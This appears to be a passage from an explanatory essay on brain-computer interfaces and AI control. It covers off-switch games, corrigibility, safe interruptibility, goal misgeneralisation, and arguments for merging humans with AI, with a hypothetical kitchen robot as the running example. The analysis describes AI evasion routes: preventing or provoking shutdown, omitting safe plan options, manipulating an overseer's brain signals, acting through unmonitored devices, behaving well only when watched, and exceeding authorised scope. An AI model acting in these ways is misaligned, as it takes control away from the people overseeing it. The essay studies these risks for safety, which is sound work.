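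Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to weaken the incentive, and have concerns about all of them. One is to make the system short-sighted, so that it doesn't pursue a long plan to seize control of its reward. This would do little to stop it from pulling out a cable, which takes a second. Another, called quantilization, is to pick at random from a set of fairly good plans instead of always taking the best. If the top-ranked plan out of 1,000 is misleading and the robot picks at random from the top 100, it will choose the misleading one 1% of the time instead of every time. But it will also miss the best honest plan most of the time. A third is to have the system imitate people, who could also pull out the cable but rarely would.

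### What richer brain data could add

So far the reward has been a single number based on a single kind of brain response. A more ambitious approach would use brain data to learn much more about what people think of a system's behaviour. Some AI researchers hope this would make it harder for a system to earn a high reward without satisfying the person.

A rating from one to ten conveys at most 3.3 bits. Few people could rate every action on 15 such scales at once, but the human brain may well respond along that many dimensions. Fifteen scales could convey up to about 50 bits per judgement, although the real figure would be lower because reactions such as disgust and disapproval often occur together.

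Measuring surprise and disapproval on separate scales would help with the doorbell. When it rings, the parent might register 9 out of 10 for surprise and 1 for disapproval, but might register 9 for both when the blade swings past the child. A robot rewarded for low disapproval would then not learn to leave the knife on the table. Separate scales wouldn't help with the oven cleaner or the grapes, because the parent doesn't disapprove of either.

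Researchers could train on richer data in at least two other ways. They could train an AI model to reproduce a person's brain activity along with their words, in the hope that it would reason more like people and not just produce similar sentences. They could also use brain data for value learning, in which a system infers what people value and acts on its conclusions. Many sets of values can explain the same choice. If the parent picks up a chipped plate, they may care about the plate or about the child's fingers, and a recording might show which. Using brain data this way rests on the same unproven hypothesis as Donoso's proposal, that brain recordings reveal something about values that behaviour doesn't.

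*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting where 16 researchers and specialists considered such ideas. One was to measure well-being by giving low-cost brain-computer interfaces to much of humanity. Another was to have an AI system test people's responses to actions it was considering, so they could at least object before it acted. Participants generally rated the approaches with the largest potential benefits as the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and they worried that advanced AI might arrive before the necessary hardware. Their rankings were quick guesses, but they fit the state of the technology. Some of the brain areas most involved in emotion, such as the amygdala, lie deep inside the brain, where scalp electrodes pick up little. Returning to some of the measurements Hibbard started with, such as skin conductance and facial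 expressions, might supply part of the missing information.

A decoder that labels a reading "disapproval" also has to learn what disapproval looks like in the parent's brain. Researchers could show the parent pictures and videos, record the brain's responses and ask the parent to rate each one. The decoder would depend on the parent's ratings, including any mistakes in them. It could still be useful when the parent is too busy to answer or has only half a second to react.

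The difficulty comes when the decoder's reading conflicts with what the person says. Suppose a parent says they don't mind a neighbour's child joining the meal, but the decoder registers strong disapproval. The decoder may be wrong. The parent may be hiding their annoyance out of politeness, in which case the reading is more accurate than what they said. Or they may feel a flash of irritation that they don't endorse and would be ashamed to see a robot act on. More electrodes could show more precisely what happened in the parent's brain, but the robot would still need another way to learn which reactions the parent wants it to follow.

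## Would a learning system go on obeying the signal?

A robot that aims to do what the parent wants has reason to obey the parent's brain signal only while the signal is more likely to be right than the robot's own estimate of those wishes. A robot with some other aim has reason to bypass the signal. Hardware that cuts power to the motors can stop either robot from moving, but a capable system can do a lot without moving.

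### Act, switch off or ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only aim is to serve a person but which is unsure how much that person would value a particular action. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a form of deference because the robot could act without the person but leaves the decision to them.

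If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The person lets good actions through and stops bad ones, so the robot keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Even a robot that is 99% sure an action is good does slightly better by waiting, because in the other 1% of cases the person prevents a mistake.

The original game has no brain link, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Let *G* be the expected gain from good actions, which is their average value multiplied by the probability that the action is good. Let *L* be the expected loss from bad actions, calculated in the same way. Then

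value of acting = *G* − *L*

value of deferring = (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*

because a wrong signal either blocks a good action or lets a bad one through. Deferring is worth more than acting if (1 − *e*)*L* is greater than *eG*, or

*L*/*G* > *e*/(1 − *e*).

Suppose carrying the teapot along a certain path is worth either +1 or −1 to the parent, and the robot is 90% sure it is worth +1. Then *G* is 0.9, *L* is 0.1 and acting is worth 0.80. If the signal is wrong 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.85, so the robot should defer. If the signal is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.70, and the robot does better by ignoring the parent.

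| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring, signal never wrong | Deferring, signal wrong 5% of the time | Deferring, signal wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

When good and bad outcomes matter equally, as they do here, the robot should defer only if it is more likely to be wrong than the signal is. A robot that is 90% sure should therefore ignore any signal that is wrong more than 10% of the time, and several of the decoders for error-related potentials (ErrPs) described earlier are wrong more often than that.

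Such a robot is still trying to do what is best for the parent. If it is 90% sure that the path is fine and then receives a "stop" from a signal that is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that the path is fine falls only to 69%. The robot still estimates that going ahead is better for the parent. If that estimate is sound, the parent is better off on average with a robot that ignores the brain link.

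Higher stakes can reverse the result. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its path is safe, but there is a 1% chance that it will scald a child, which is 100 times as bad as delivering a cup of tea is good. Acting then has a slightly negative expected value, while deferring is worth about 0.59 times as much as the tea, even if the signal is wrong 20% of the time. With that signal, this robot should defer whenever the bad outcome is more than about 25 times as bad as the good one is good. A robot can therefore have reason to defer even to a poor decoder, provided that it has a realistic estimate of how bad a scald is.

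Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes mostly when little depends on the decision. People tend to take more care when more is at stake, so this is a reasonable model of someone pressing a button. It fits a brain-computer interface less well, because an electrode can slip as easily while the robot is carrying boiling water as during a harmless task.

### When the robot can predict the answer

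A more accurate link makes the signal more worth obeying, but may also give the robot less reason to wait for the signal. A robot that has recorded the parent's reactions for years might predict what they would think of any plan it considers. If its predictions were perfect, it would learn nothing new by waiting. It could drop the plans the parent would reject and carry out the others immediately.

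The bottom row of the table shows this limit. A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect signal and does worse by deferring to one that is sometimes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of an action's value should defer to a person only if that person never makes the wrong choice.

A robot like this could behave well as long as its predictions were right. But if it were certain and mistaken, it would have no reason to wait for the signal that could correct it. Collecting more brain data makes this worse if the robot's confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

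Some people shouldn't have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car's estimate of what it should do is good and the child can't judge whether it is driving badly. The same would apply to the kitchen robot if the three-year-old put on the cap.

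Engineers can't solve the problem simply by making the robot very unsure of itself, because it would then ask about every plate. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance.

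The game also leaves out every other source of information about what the person wants. If the robot could learn this from a camera or old recordings, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. A household robot would have many such sources.

### Orders that look like mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that works out what they want and acts on it can do better than one that obeys every order, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

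This works if the robot's model of the person includes everything they care about. Suppose the kitchen robot scores paths by time, noise and spills, but not by distance from the child. It assumes that the parent wants less time, noise and spillage. The parent orders it to take the wide path, which is slower, no quieter and no less likely to cause a spill. However the robot weighs those three things, the wide path never scores best, so it treats the order as a slip and carries the knife past the child.

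In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more and still outperformed the one that always followed orders. An engineer who isn't sure whether the person cares about something should therefore include it in the model.

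The researchers also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and counts how often its model can account for them. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

A noisy brain link would make this test harder to interpret. An order that makes no sense to the robot might come from a gap in its model or from a decoding error. Continuing to obey is sensible if the model is wrong, but if the decoder is wrong, the robot will be carrying out orders the parent never gave.

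Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test can also fail when every order seems to make sense. Suppose the robot's software doesn't distinguish putting a knife down at the back of the counter from putting it down at the edge of the table. During the trial, the parent always has it put knives at the back of the counter. The robot predicts "put the knife down" correctly every time and passes the test, but once it is free to choose, it puts the knife down next to the child.

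Carey then considers a case in which the robot has a one-in-ten chance of containing a programming error that makes it count a disaster as a great success. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which the good outcomes can't offset.

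| What happens when the person orders a shutdown | Best average result the person can get |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Below zero |
| The robot always shuts down | 0.9 |
| The robot always shuts down but can avoid situations where the button works | Below zero |

A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects carrying on to lead to a success worth 54. A built-in override works if the robot can't avoid it. Carey would like shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can check thoroughly, so that it still works if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere.

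### A robot with other aims

Suppose instead that the kitchen robot's goal is to clear the table, whatever the parent thinks. Being stopped would keep it from clearing the table, so it has a reason to prevent the stop even without an instinct for self-preservation. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that the same is true of a system pursuing almost any goal. Such a system also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal. If the parent made the robot care more about the child than about the table, it would clear fewer tables, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. Knowing that its designers had intended a different goal wouldn't remove this incentive.

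niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, applies this argument to brain links. If a person can overwrite an AI agent's policy through a BCI, the agent is under "strong instrumental pressure" to take that ability away, since losing its policy would get in the way of whatever else it is doing. The essay assumes that AI systems maximise something, and niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, says so openly.

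Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible system lets people change it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs safety measures or at least reports when they break, and makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too. A corrigible kitchen robot would tell the parent that the cap's battery was running low. According to Nayebi (2026), this approach is attractive because engineers don't have to specify everything people value if the system remains open to correction.

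Rewarding the robot for stopping could secure this cooperation, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for clearing the table, and there is a 20% chance that the parent will stop it. The robot can either prevent the stop or provoke it, and doing either reduces its total reward by 1.

| Value to the robot of stopping on request | Leave the parent alone | Prevent the stop | Provoke the stop |
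|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

The robot interferes with the cap if stopping is worth too little. If stopping is worth too much, it might swing the knife at the child to make the parent stop it. The robot leaves the parent alone only when stopping and finishing are worth about the same.

Soares and colleagues examine a formula that maintains this balance by compensating the robot for whatever it would have gained if the parent hadn't stopped it. But a robot compensated this way has no incentive to keep the stop working. If it were writing software for a second kitchen robot and including a stop function took an extra second, it would leave the function out.

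The formula also rewards manipulation. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the robot if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the robot expects 5 on average. The robot then builds a device that presses its own stop button on tails. The button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values an unpressed button at 10 and gives the robot the same amount when the device presses it. The robot therefore gets 10 either way. In a kitchen, the robot might plan to do something alarming whenever it breaks a plate, so that the parent stops it and it receives the compensation.

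Soares and colleagues also find penalties for deception inadequate, because the robot would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements. They studied idealised systems that maximise a quantity perfectly, and suggested that a solution might have to abandon that framework.

### What a robot learns from interruptions

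A robot can also learn by trial and error to avoid interruptions, without planning to resist them. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it outside. If the parent keeps stopping the kitchen robot when it moves knives, it might learn to move them when the parent isn't wearing the cap.

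Orseau and Armstrong look for learning methods that are safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run the robot behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some existing methods qualify, including Q-learning, which uses the formula given earlier for updating *Q*. That formula assumes that the robot will take its best next action, so the estimate doesn't fall if a person then forces the robot to do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot really takes next, even if a person forced it, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

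The proofs for these two methods assume that the robot faces a limited number of situations and keeps trying every action in each of them. For the robot to explore enough, the interruptions must also fail some of the time, though less and less often as it learns. This is a problem if the veto is meant to stop a robot from misusing a bread knife. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, which engineers often use to train robots, can be made safe in this way.

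Most importantly, safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward wrongly favours the short path past the child, a safely interruptible robot will return to that path after every stop, because it has learned nothing from the parent's objection. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot lets the person stop it because a stop is evidence of what they want. An engineer who uses the same ErrP as both a veto and a reward wants the robot to learn from the parent's objections without learning to avoid them, and safe interruptibility doesn't provide both.

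Another reply to the argument about resistance is that trained robots may not pursue goals consistently enough for it to apply. To remove an override deliberately, a robot has to recognise that the override exists, foresee that someone will use it and stick to one goal long enough to act. A trained policy might be closer to a collection of habits. It could clear tables reliably without treating the parent's cap as an obstacle.

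This is a good reply for the robot arms described so far, which mostly learned a few movements or a single task. It is weaker for a robot run by a general-purpose AI system that can make plans, write software and reason about its supervisors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, though these agents operated computers, not robots.

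### Good behaviour with a different goal underneath

A robot trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, one that fits its training but leads it to do something unintended in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose the parent was in the room wearing the cap on every evening of training, and the decoder never made a mistake. The robot may still have learned to keep knives away from children only while someone in a cap is watching. It would earn the same rewards as a robot that always keeps them away, so the rewards alone don't determine which goal the robot learns. That also depends on how its learning method generalises, which engineers can't easily predict or control.

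A robot rewarded for stopping when the signal arrives might learn to stop when the parent objects. It might instead learn to stop whenever the decoder reports an ErrP, even if the decoder is obviously broken. Or it might learn to avoid situations in which the decoder reports one, for example by working where the parent can't see it. All three could look like obedience during supervised training.

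More observation of the same kind doesn't settle the matter. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a similar result for a robot trying to infer a person's goal. If the person's action suits two goals equally well, the robot can't become certain from it which goal is right, however rational the person is. The parent has the same difficulty in reverse. If they start out thinking the good goal is four times as likely as the bad one, the odds will still be four to one after a thousand evenings on which both goals would lead to the same behaviour.

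To learn more, the parent needs evenings on which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. They could take off the cap, leave the room and watch through a hidden camera, with a doll in the child's chair. If the robot behaves well in all 20 such tests, the parent can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave on no more than about 14% of unsupervised evenings. The tests are also weak evidence about a robot that can tell a doll from a child. A better brain decoder wouldn't help, because it records the parent's brain activity, not what the robot has learned.

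### Cutting the power

An engineer could try to make the robot's goal irrelevant by putting a circuit between the battery and the motors. The circuit would supply power only while a valid signal arrives from the parent's brain. This is a strict form of the rule that a robot may move only with permission. If the robot's software can't reach the circuit, no change to its policy or goal will let it drive the motors without that signal.

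Suppose each permission lasts one second, and separate hardware limits the robot's hand to 25 centimetres a second. After the last permission, the hand can travel at most 25 centimetres plus its braking distance. This is true whether the robot is trying to protect the child, clear the table or remove the cap. No training method offers a comparable guarantee. The circuit is also close to the small, checkable module that Carey wants.

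Brakes still have to hold the arm up when the power goes off. The harder problem is that the circuit depends on a decoder, which is large and hard to check. If the decoder mistakes rest for permission in 5% of one-second periods, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 95% chance of switching the motors on at least once during a minute when the parent means to keep them off. A parent who can use their hands could control the same circuit far more reliably by holding down a switch.

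The circuit also determines only when the robot can move. While the power is on, the robot's policy chooses each movement, so the parent's permission to wipe the table also lets it pick up the knife. Engineers can add a screen that shows each plan before the parent approves it, but the robot's software produces the plans. If its goal is to clear the table quickly, it might show three fast routes and leave out the slow one that avoids the child, and the parent would approve every movement without seeing the route they would have preferred.

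The robot could also influence the parent's decision through how and when it presents a plan. It could show the route from a camera angle that leaves out the child, or ask for permission when the parent is tired. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. The circuit can prevent the robot from moving without an instruction, but it can't prevent such influence. A robot that tampers with its reward by changing the parent's brain activity could also obtain permission that way.

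A robot with a loudspeaker and an internet connection can also act while its motors are off. It could turn on the oven, unlock the front door, ask an older child to carry the teapot, or write software for another machine whose motors the circuit doesn't control. In each case the robot would avoid the situations in which the button works, as Carey's faulty robot did.

Engineers could require permission for each of these actions as well, but the parent would soon fall behind. A parent making one decision every four seconds could approve or reject 900 actions in an hour, while a computer can send that many messages in a few seconds. Leaving out the internet connection would be more practical. The circuit offers much better protection on a robot arm bolted to the counter that can't send messages than on a humanoid that also runs the house.

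## Would a closer link between brain and machine change the answer?

A faster link would let a person and an AI system exchange more information, but it wouldn't by itself give them the same goals. People who favour merging with AI hope the system would become part of the person, leaving no separate agent to control. That seems plausible only if the system already serves the person's goals. If it has other goals, a link that also sends signals into the brain gives it a new way to influence its supervisor.

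### Three hopes for brain links

niplav cites a division of the possible benefits into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Enhancement means that a BCI helps people think better. A user might look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold about 11 items in mind instead of seven, or send someone a complicated idea without having to explain it. Alignment aid means that brain recordings supply data about what people value, as in the proposals to use them as rewards. In both cases the person and the AI system remain separate, and somebody still has to control the system. Only the advocates of merging claim to remove that need.

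Their best argument starts from how Elon Musk described the brain to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). Musk said the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much smarter than the limbic system, which supplies urges such as hunger. Yet the cortex devotes much of its effort to satisfying the limbic system. He said phones and computers already form a third layer that serves both. AI could join this layer, and people would remain useful to it as a "source of will". On this view, greater intelligence needn't lead to disobedience, because a smarter part of each person already serves a simpler one.

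In a 2017 essay that niplav quotes at length, the writer Tim Urban described how this might feel. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, Urban suggested, a person whose AI layer solved a problem would think "I got it", and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being in two minds. He had at first pictured the AI as a voice in his head, which still seemed like an outsider, but he came to think that "the AI would be me".

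Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that merging people with machines is urgent because two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. He would rather have a single team whose members care about one another. Dazed's *Braaains* quotes his alternative, in which humanity serves as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.) Altman used the term "merging" quite broadly. He thought it had already begun with phones, and that a close friendship with a chatbot might count.

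Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A very capable AI system is dangerous because it is a separate agent whose goals may conflict with ours.
2. With enough bandwidth, the system would become a further layer of the person.
3. A layer of a person serves that person's ends.

It follows that there would be no separate agent left to control.

### What Musk, Altman and their companies say now

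In a 2017 speech in Dubai, quoted by Linux Magazine, Musk said that a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". He repeated a version of this claim in an interview with Chinese state television on 23 September 2026, reported in 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026). He put peak human communication at about 100 bits per second (ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate) and communication between computers at trillions. He argued that anything that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines, but acknowledged that present devices are far from the interface he has in mind.

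Two years earlier, he had told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second within about five years. Even so, he would consider augmenting healthy people only after thousands of patients had used the implant for years with minimal risk.

Altman's recent statements are milder. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes an essay in which he writes that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 warning with a newer promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them.

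He is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, which was publicly announced in January 2026. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed cites reports that it is valued at about $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman takes part "in a personal capacity".

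Merge Labs wants to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into tissue, while existing implants go only a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. The founders also want to put proteins into neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Core Memory expects this to require gene therapy, and no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take many years and says there is "still a lot of scientific risk".

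Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) describes a rival, Bridge Neurotech, which has $13.5 million. The company plans a wearable ultrasound device that would track blood flow, which follows neural activity. Researchers from the nonprofit that preceded both companies have used ultrasound to detect brain activity related to hearing in people with head injuries. But blood flow takes seconds to respond, so a device that relied on it alone could be too slow to stop a robot's arm, even if it covered much of the brain.

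Blania told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as advanced AI, because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. OpenAI similarly hopes for a more natural way to use AI. These are claims about enhancement and convenience, and neither company's stated purpose includes keeping AI under control. An investor could therefore believe OpenAI's whole announcement and still reject the merging argument. OpenAI also expects AI to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", which is again shared autonomy, so the woman whose robot kept bringing tea would have the same difficulty with a more expensive headset.

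Journalists sometimes describe the merging of brains and AI as further along than it is. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, describes him as someone who would have AI fused into his brain. But Arbaugh's implant only sends signals out, and any AI he uses to write an email runs outside his head. According to Infobae, only about a hundred people have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials.

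### Would another layer share the person's goals?

It is hard to test whether enough bandwidth would turn an AI system into part of a person, because advocates of the idea rarely explain what merging involves. niplav looked for a clear account and found none. One fairly concrete possibility is to replace the parts of an AI system most likely to go wrong with human thinking. For example, people with BCIs could make all the long-term plans and leave the short steps to the AI. Another is for a person to follow the system's reasoning as it happens and object when it goes wrong. Both are ways to supervise a machine, but they work only because the person and the machine can still disagree.

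Urban mostly describes what merging would feel like, and feelings are poor evidence of who is in control. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, people could feel strongly in control of a movement that software had corrected for them. A person might likewise think "I got it" when the AI layer had chosen the answer for reasons other than the person's. If anything, this would make the system harder to supervise, because people rarely check whether their thoughts came from somewhere else.

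Musk's comparison with the cortex is a better argument, because it concerns what the layers do. niplav objects that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser with different goals from the cortex. That objection works against Urban's version, which compares the AI to the limbic system, but not against Musk's, in which the AI resembles the cortex, the smarter part that serves the simpler one. A stronger reply is that the cortex and the limbic system developed together in one body. Neither can leave it, and both die if the person starves. An AI system is trained separately and could keep running after its user dies.

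Even the way the cortex serves the limbic system should worry us. Musk points out that most human sex is for pleasure rather than for having children. Evolution produced the urge because it led to children, but the cortex enables us to satisfy it without having any. In Musk's hopeful scenario, the AI "is simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". Hibbard's early proposal had much the same aim. Bostrom's example of electrodes in the pleasure centres applies to both, and a merged AI might already have electrodes in the brain.

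An advocate of merging could reply that the AI layer wouldn't have goals of its own. A memory aid that only retrieves what its user asks for could reasonably count as part of the user, much as a notebook might. This seems right, but such a system isn't the kind that poses the danger. If a system does pursue goals, somebody first has to make sure they match the user's, and anyone who says the layer serves the person is assuming this has been done. Musk has recently made the same assumption, complaining in both 2024 and 2026 that even a friendly AI would find people painfully slow. More bandwidth would help a friendly AI learn what its user wants, but it wouldn't make an unfriendly AI friendly.

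### How long would a speed advantage last?

niplav suspects that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. A person with a keyboard can already rate an AI system's behaviour or inspect its workings, and a BCI would let them do the same things more quickly. If the link makes a supervisor twice as fast and the AI then becomes twice as fast, the advantage is gone.

We can work out how long a gain lasts. If the link multiplies the supervisor's speed by *k*, and the machine's speed doubles every *T* months, the machine cancels the gain after

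*t* = *T* log₂ *k*

months. The table uses two assumed doubling times.

| Gain in the supervisor's speed | Machine doubles every 12 months | Machine doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Even large gains in *k* add little time. Such gains are also unlikely, because *k* depends on how fast a person can judge what the machine is doing, and better electrodes don't change that speed.

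Small gains in supervision speed could still be valuable while AI systems work at close to human speed. Suppose a supervisor can check 40 plans an hour, and a brain link raises that to 80. If the system produces 60 plans an hour, the link lets the supervisor check all of them instead of two-thirds. If it produces 6,000, the share checked rises only from 0.7% to 1.3%. An advocate can therefore defend brain links as a way to get through a dangerous few years, during which researchers might find a more lasting solution. This is a reasonable argument for faster supervision, but it doesn't support the idea that the supervisor and the machine become one.

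The benefit would also depend on who used the devices. niplav notes that the researchers who make AI more powerful could use BCIs too, so faster thinking might bring both the danger and the remedies sooner. A company could avoid this by reserving its devices for safety researchers, but Mikhail Shapiro, a scientist who co-founded Merge Labs, told Core Memory that he wants as many people as possible to use its technology. Thinking faster also doesn't necessarily make people wiser, and niplav worries that someone with greatly increased intelligence might become drunk with power. After weighing these arguments, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still expected more from other work, such as interpreting what happens inside AI systems.

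### When the person slows the team down

As long as AI systems are worse than people at a task, a person paired with one will usually outperform the system alone. Once the system is better at nearly every part of the task, the person may hold it back. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of machine work and one minute of human decisions, and an AI working alone could make those decisions in no extra time. The pair takes 11 minutes and the AI alone takes ten, a small difference. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the AI alone finishes in six seconds and the pair in 66.

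A company that kept people in the loop would then be 11 times slower than a rival that didn't. niplav adds that the AI might come to reason with concepts it would have to translate for its human partner, which would take still more time.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* presents competition as a reason to merge. It argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and that limits strict enough to prevent this fusion would require a great deal of surveillance and coercion. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors anticipate that people may feel compelled to augment their brains. A person with a brain link may outcompete a person without one, but the same competitive pressure would then favour companies that remove the person altogether.

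Governments or customers could insist on human involvement even when it is slower, as passengers might insist on a pilot. People could also limit themselves to a few important decisions. If a person spends one minute on decisions for every day of machine work, the delay is negligible. This division of work fits Musk's idea of people as a source of will, since they would supply the purpose and leave the rest to the AI.

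Speech is often fast enough if people give robots only goals, which weakens the case for a high-bandwidth brain link. If people also supply the details, they slow the robots down, even with a faster link. A brain link would help most with goals that are hard to put into words.

### Signals that travel into the brain

Most of the brain links described so far only measure brain activity. For an AI's answer to arrive as the user's own thought, the link would also have to change that activity. Simple versions of such links are already in development. Musk told Fridman about Blindsight, a Neuralink product intended to let blind people see by triggering neurons in the visual cortex. Shapiro says that ultrasound could change brain activity as well as measure it.

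niplav argues that write access would make it easier for a hostile AI to take control of a person. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them with words, and they have some defences against it. They have had no reason to develop defences against interference with their neurons. Confining the link to a small region may not be enough either, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments.

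Suppose the parent in the kitchen has an implant that can both read and write. As the robot swings the knife past the child, it could use the implant to dampen the parent's alarm. The parent would feel calm, the decoder would detect no error, and the robot could continue with what looked like permission. Even a device that only restored vision could show the parent a table with no child beside it. This is still speculative, since nobody has shown that present devices can control emotions or beliefs so precisely. But the precision needed for merging would also make this kind of interference possible.

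The obvious safeguard is a link that only reads from the brain, which niplav accepts would rule out direct takeover. Engineers could leave out the hardware for stimulating neurons, so that no software change could add the ability. The AI could still learn about its user's psychology from the recordings and influence the user through what they see and hear. For instance, a capable AI might arrange its internal workings so that they suggested to a user inspecting them that it was suffering from its confinement, a risk that exists without a brain link too.

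A read-only link is therefore a much safer design for supervising a machine, but it gives up most of what Urban described. The link could carry the user's thoughts to the AI, but the AI's output would still reach the user as words on a screen or a voice in the ear. Someone who wants a medical implant such as Blindsight has a good reason to accept some writing to the brain, but a supervisor who only wants to keep a robot under control does not.

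### Brain links for oversight and for building AI

Tom Burns has a narrower aim than merging. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, he considers whether BCIs could help people supervise general or superintelligent AI within five years, and whether this would be technically and economically feasible. He hopes they would allow real-time oversight, faster intervention and better alignment. The talk lays groundwork for a research roadmap and does not report on a tested system.

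There is limited evidence that a closer link would help people intervene faster. The 130 milliseconds gained in the simulated driving study could matter for a robot's arm, but they would matter much less for an AI system that writes software, because the supervisor might need minutes to understand the code before having any reaction worth detecting. A five-year horizon also leaves little time to develop implants that healthy supervisors would accept, so the work would probably have to rely on EEG or other wearable devices. A useful experiment would give one group of supervisors a brain link and another an ordinary stop button, then compare how many harmful actions each group prevented and how many harmless ones it interrupted.

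Better brain links could also affect AI safety even if nobody used them to supervise AI. McCay (2026) summarises the "neural democratisation of AI" hypothesis, which he and Michael Bain published in 2024. Advanced neurotechnology would produce more brain data, which would help neuroscientists build better models of the brain. AI researchers could use these models to design systems that need fewer examples and less energy to train. More companies and countries could then afford to build the most advanced AI, and governments would find it harder to regulate them all.

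Musk uses a similar phrase for something he wants. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he describes Neuralink's long-term aim as symbiosis with AI and "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that nobody has a monopoly on it. He was talking about who benefits from AI, whereas Bain and McCay are concerned with who can build it. If brain research made powerful AI cheap to build, it might prevent a monopoly but also give developers whom no regulator was watching access to dangerous systems.

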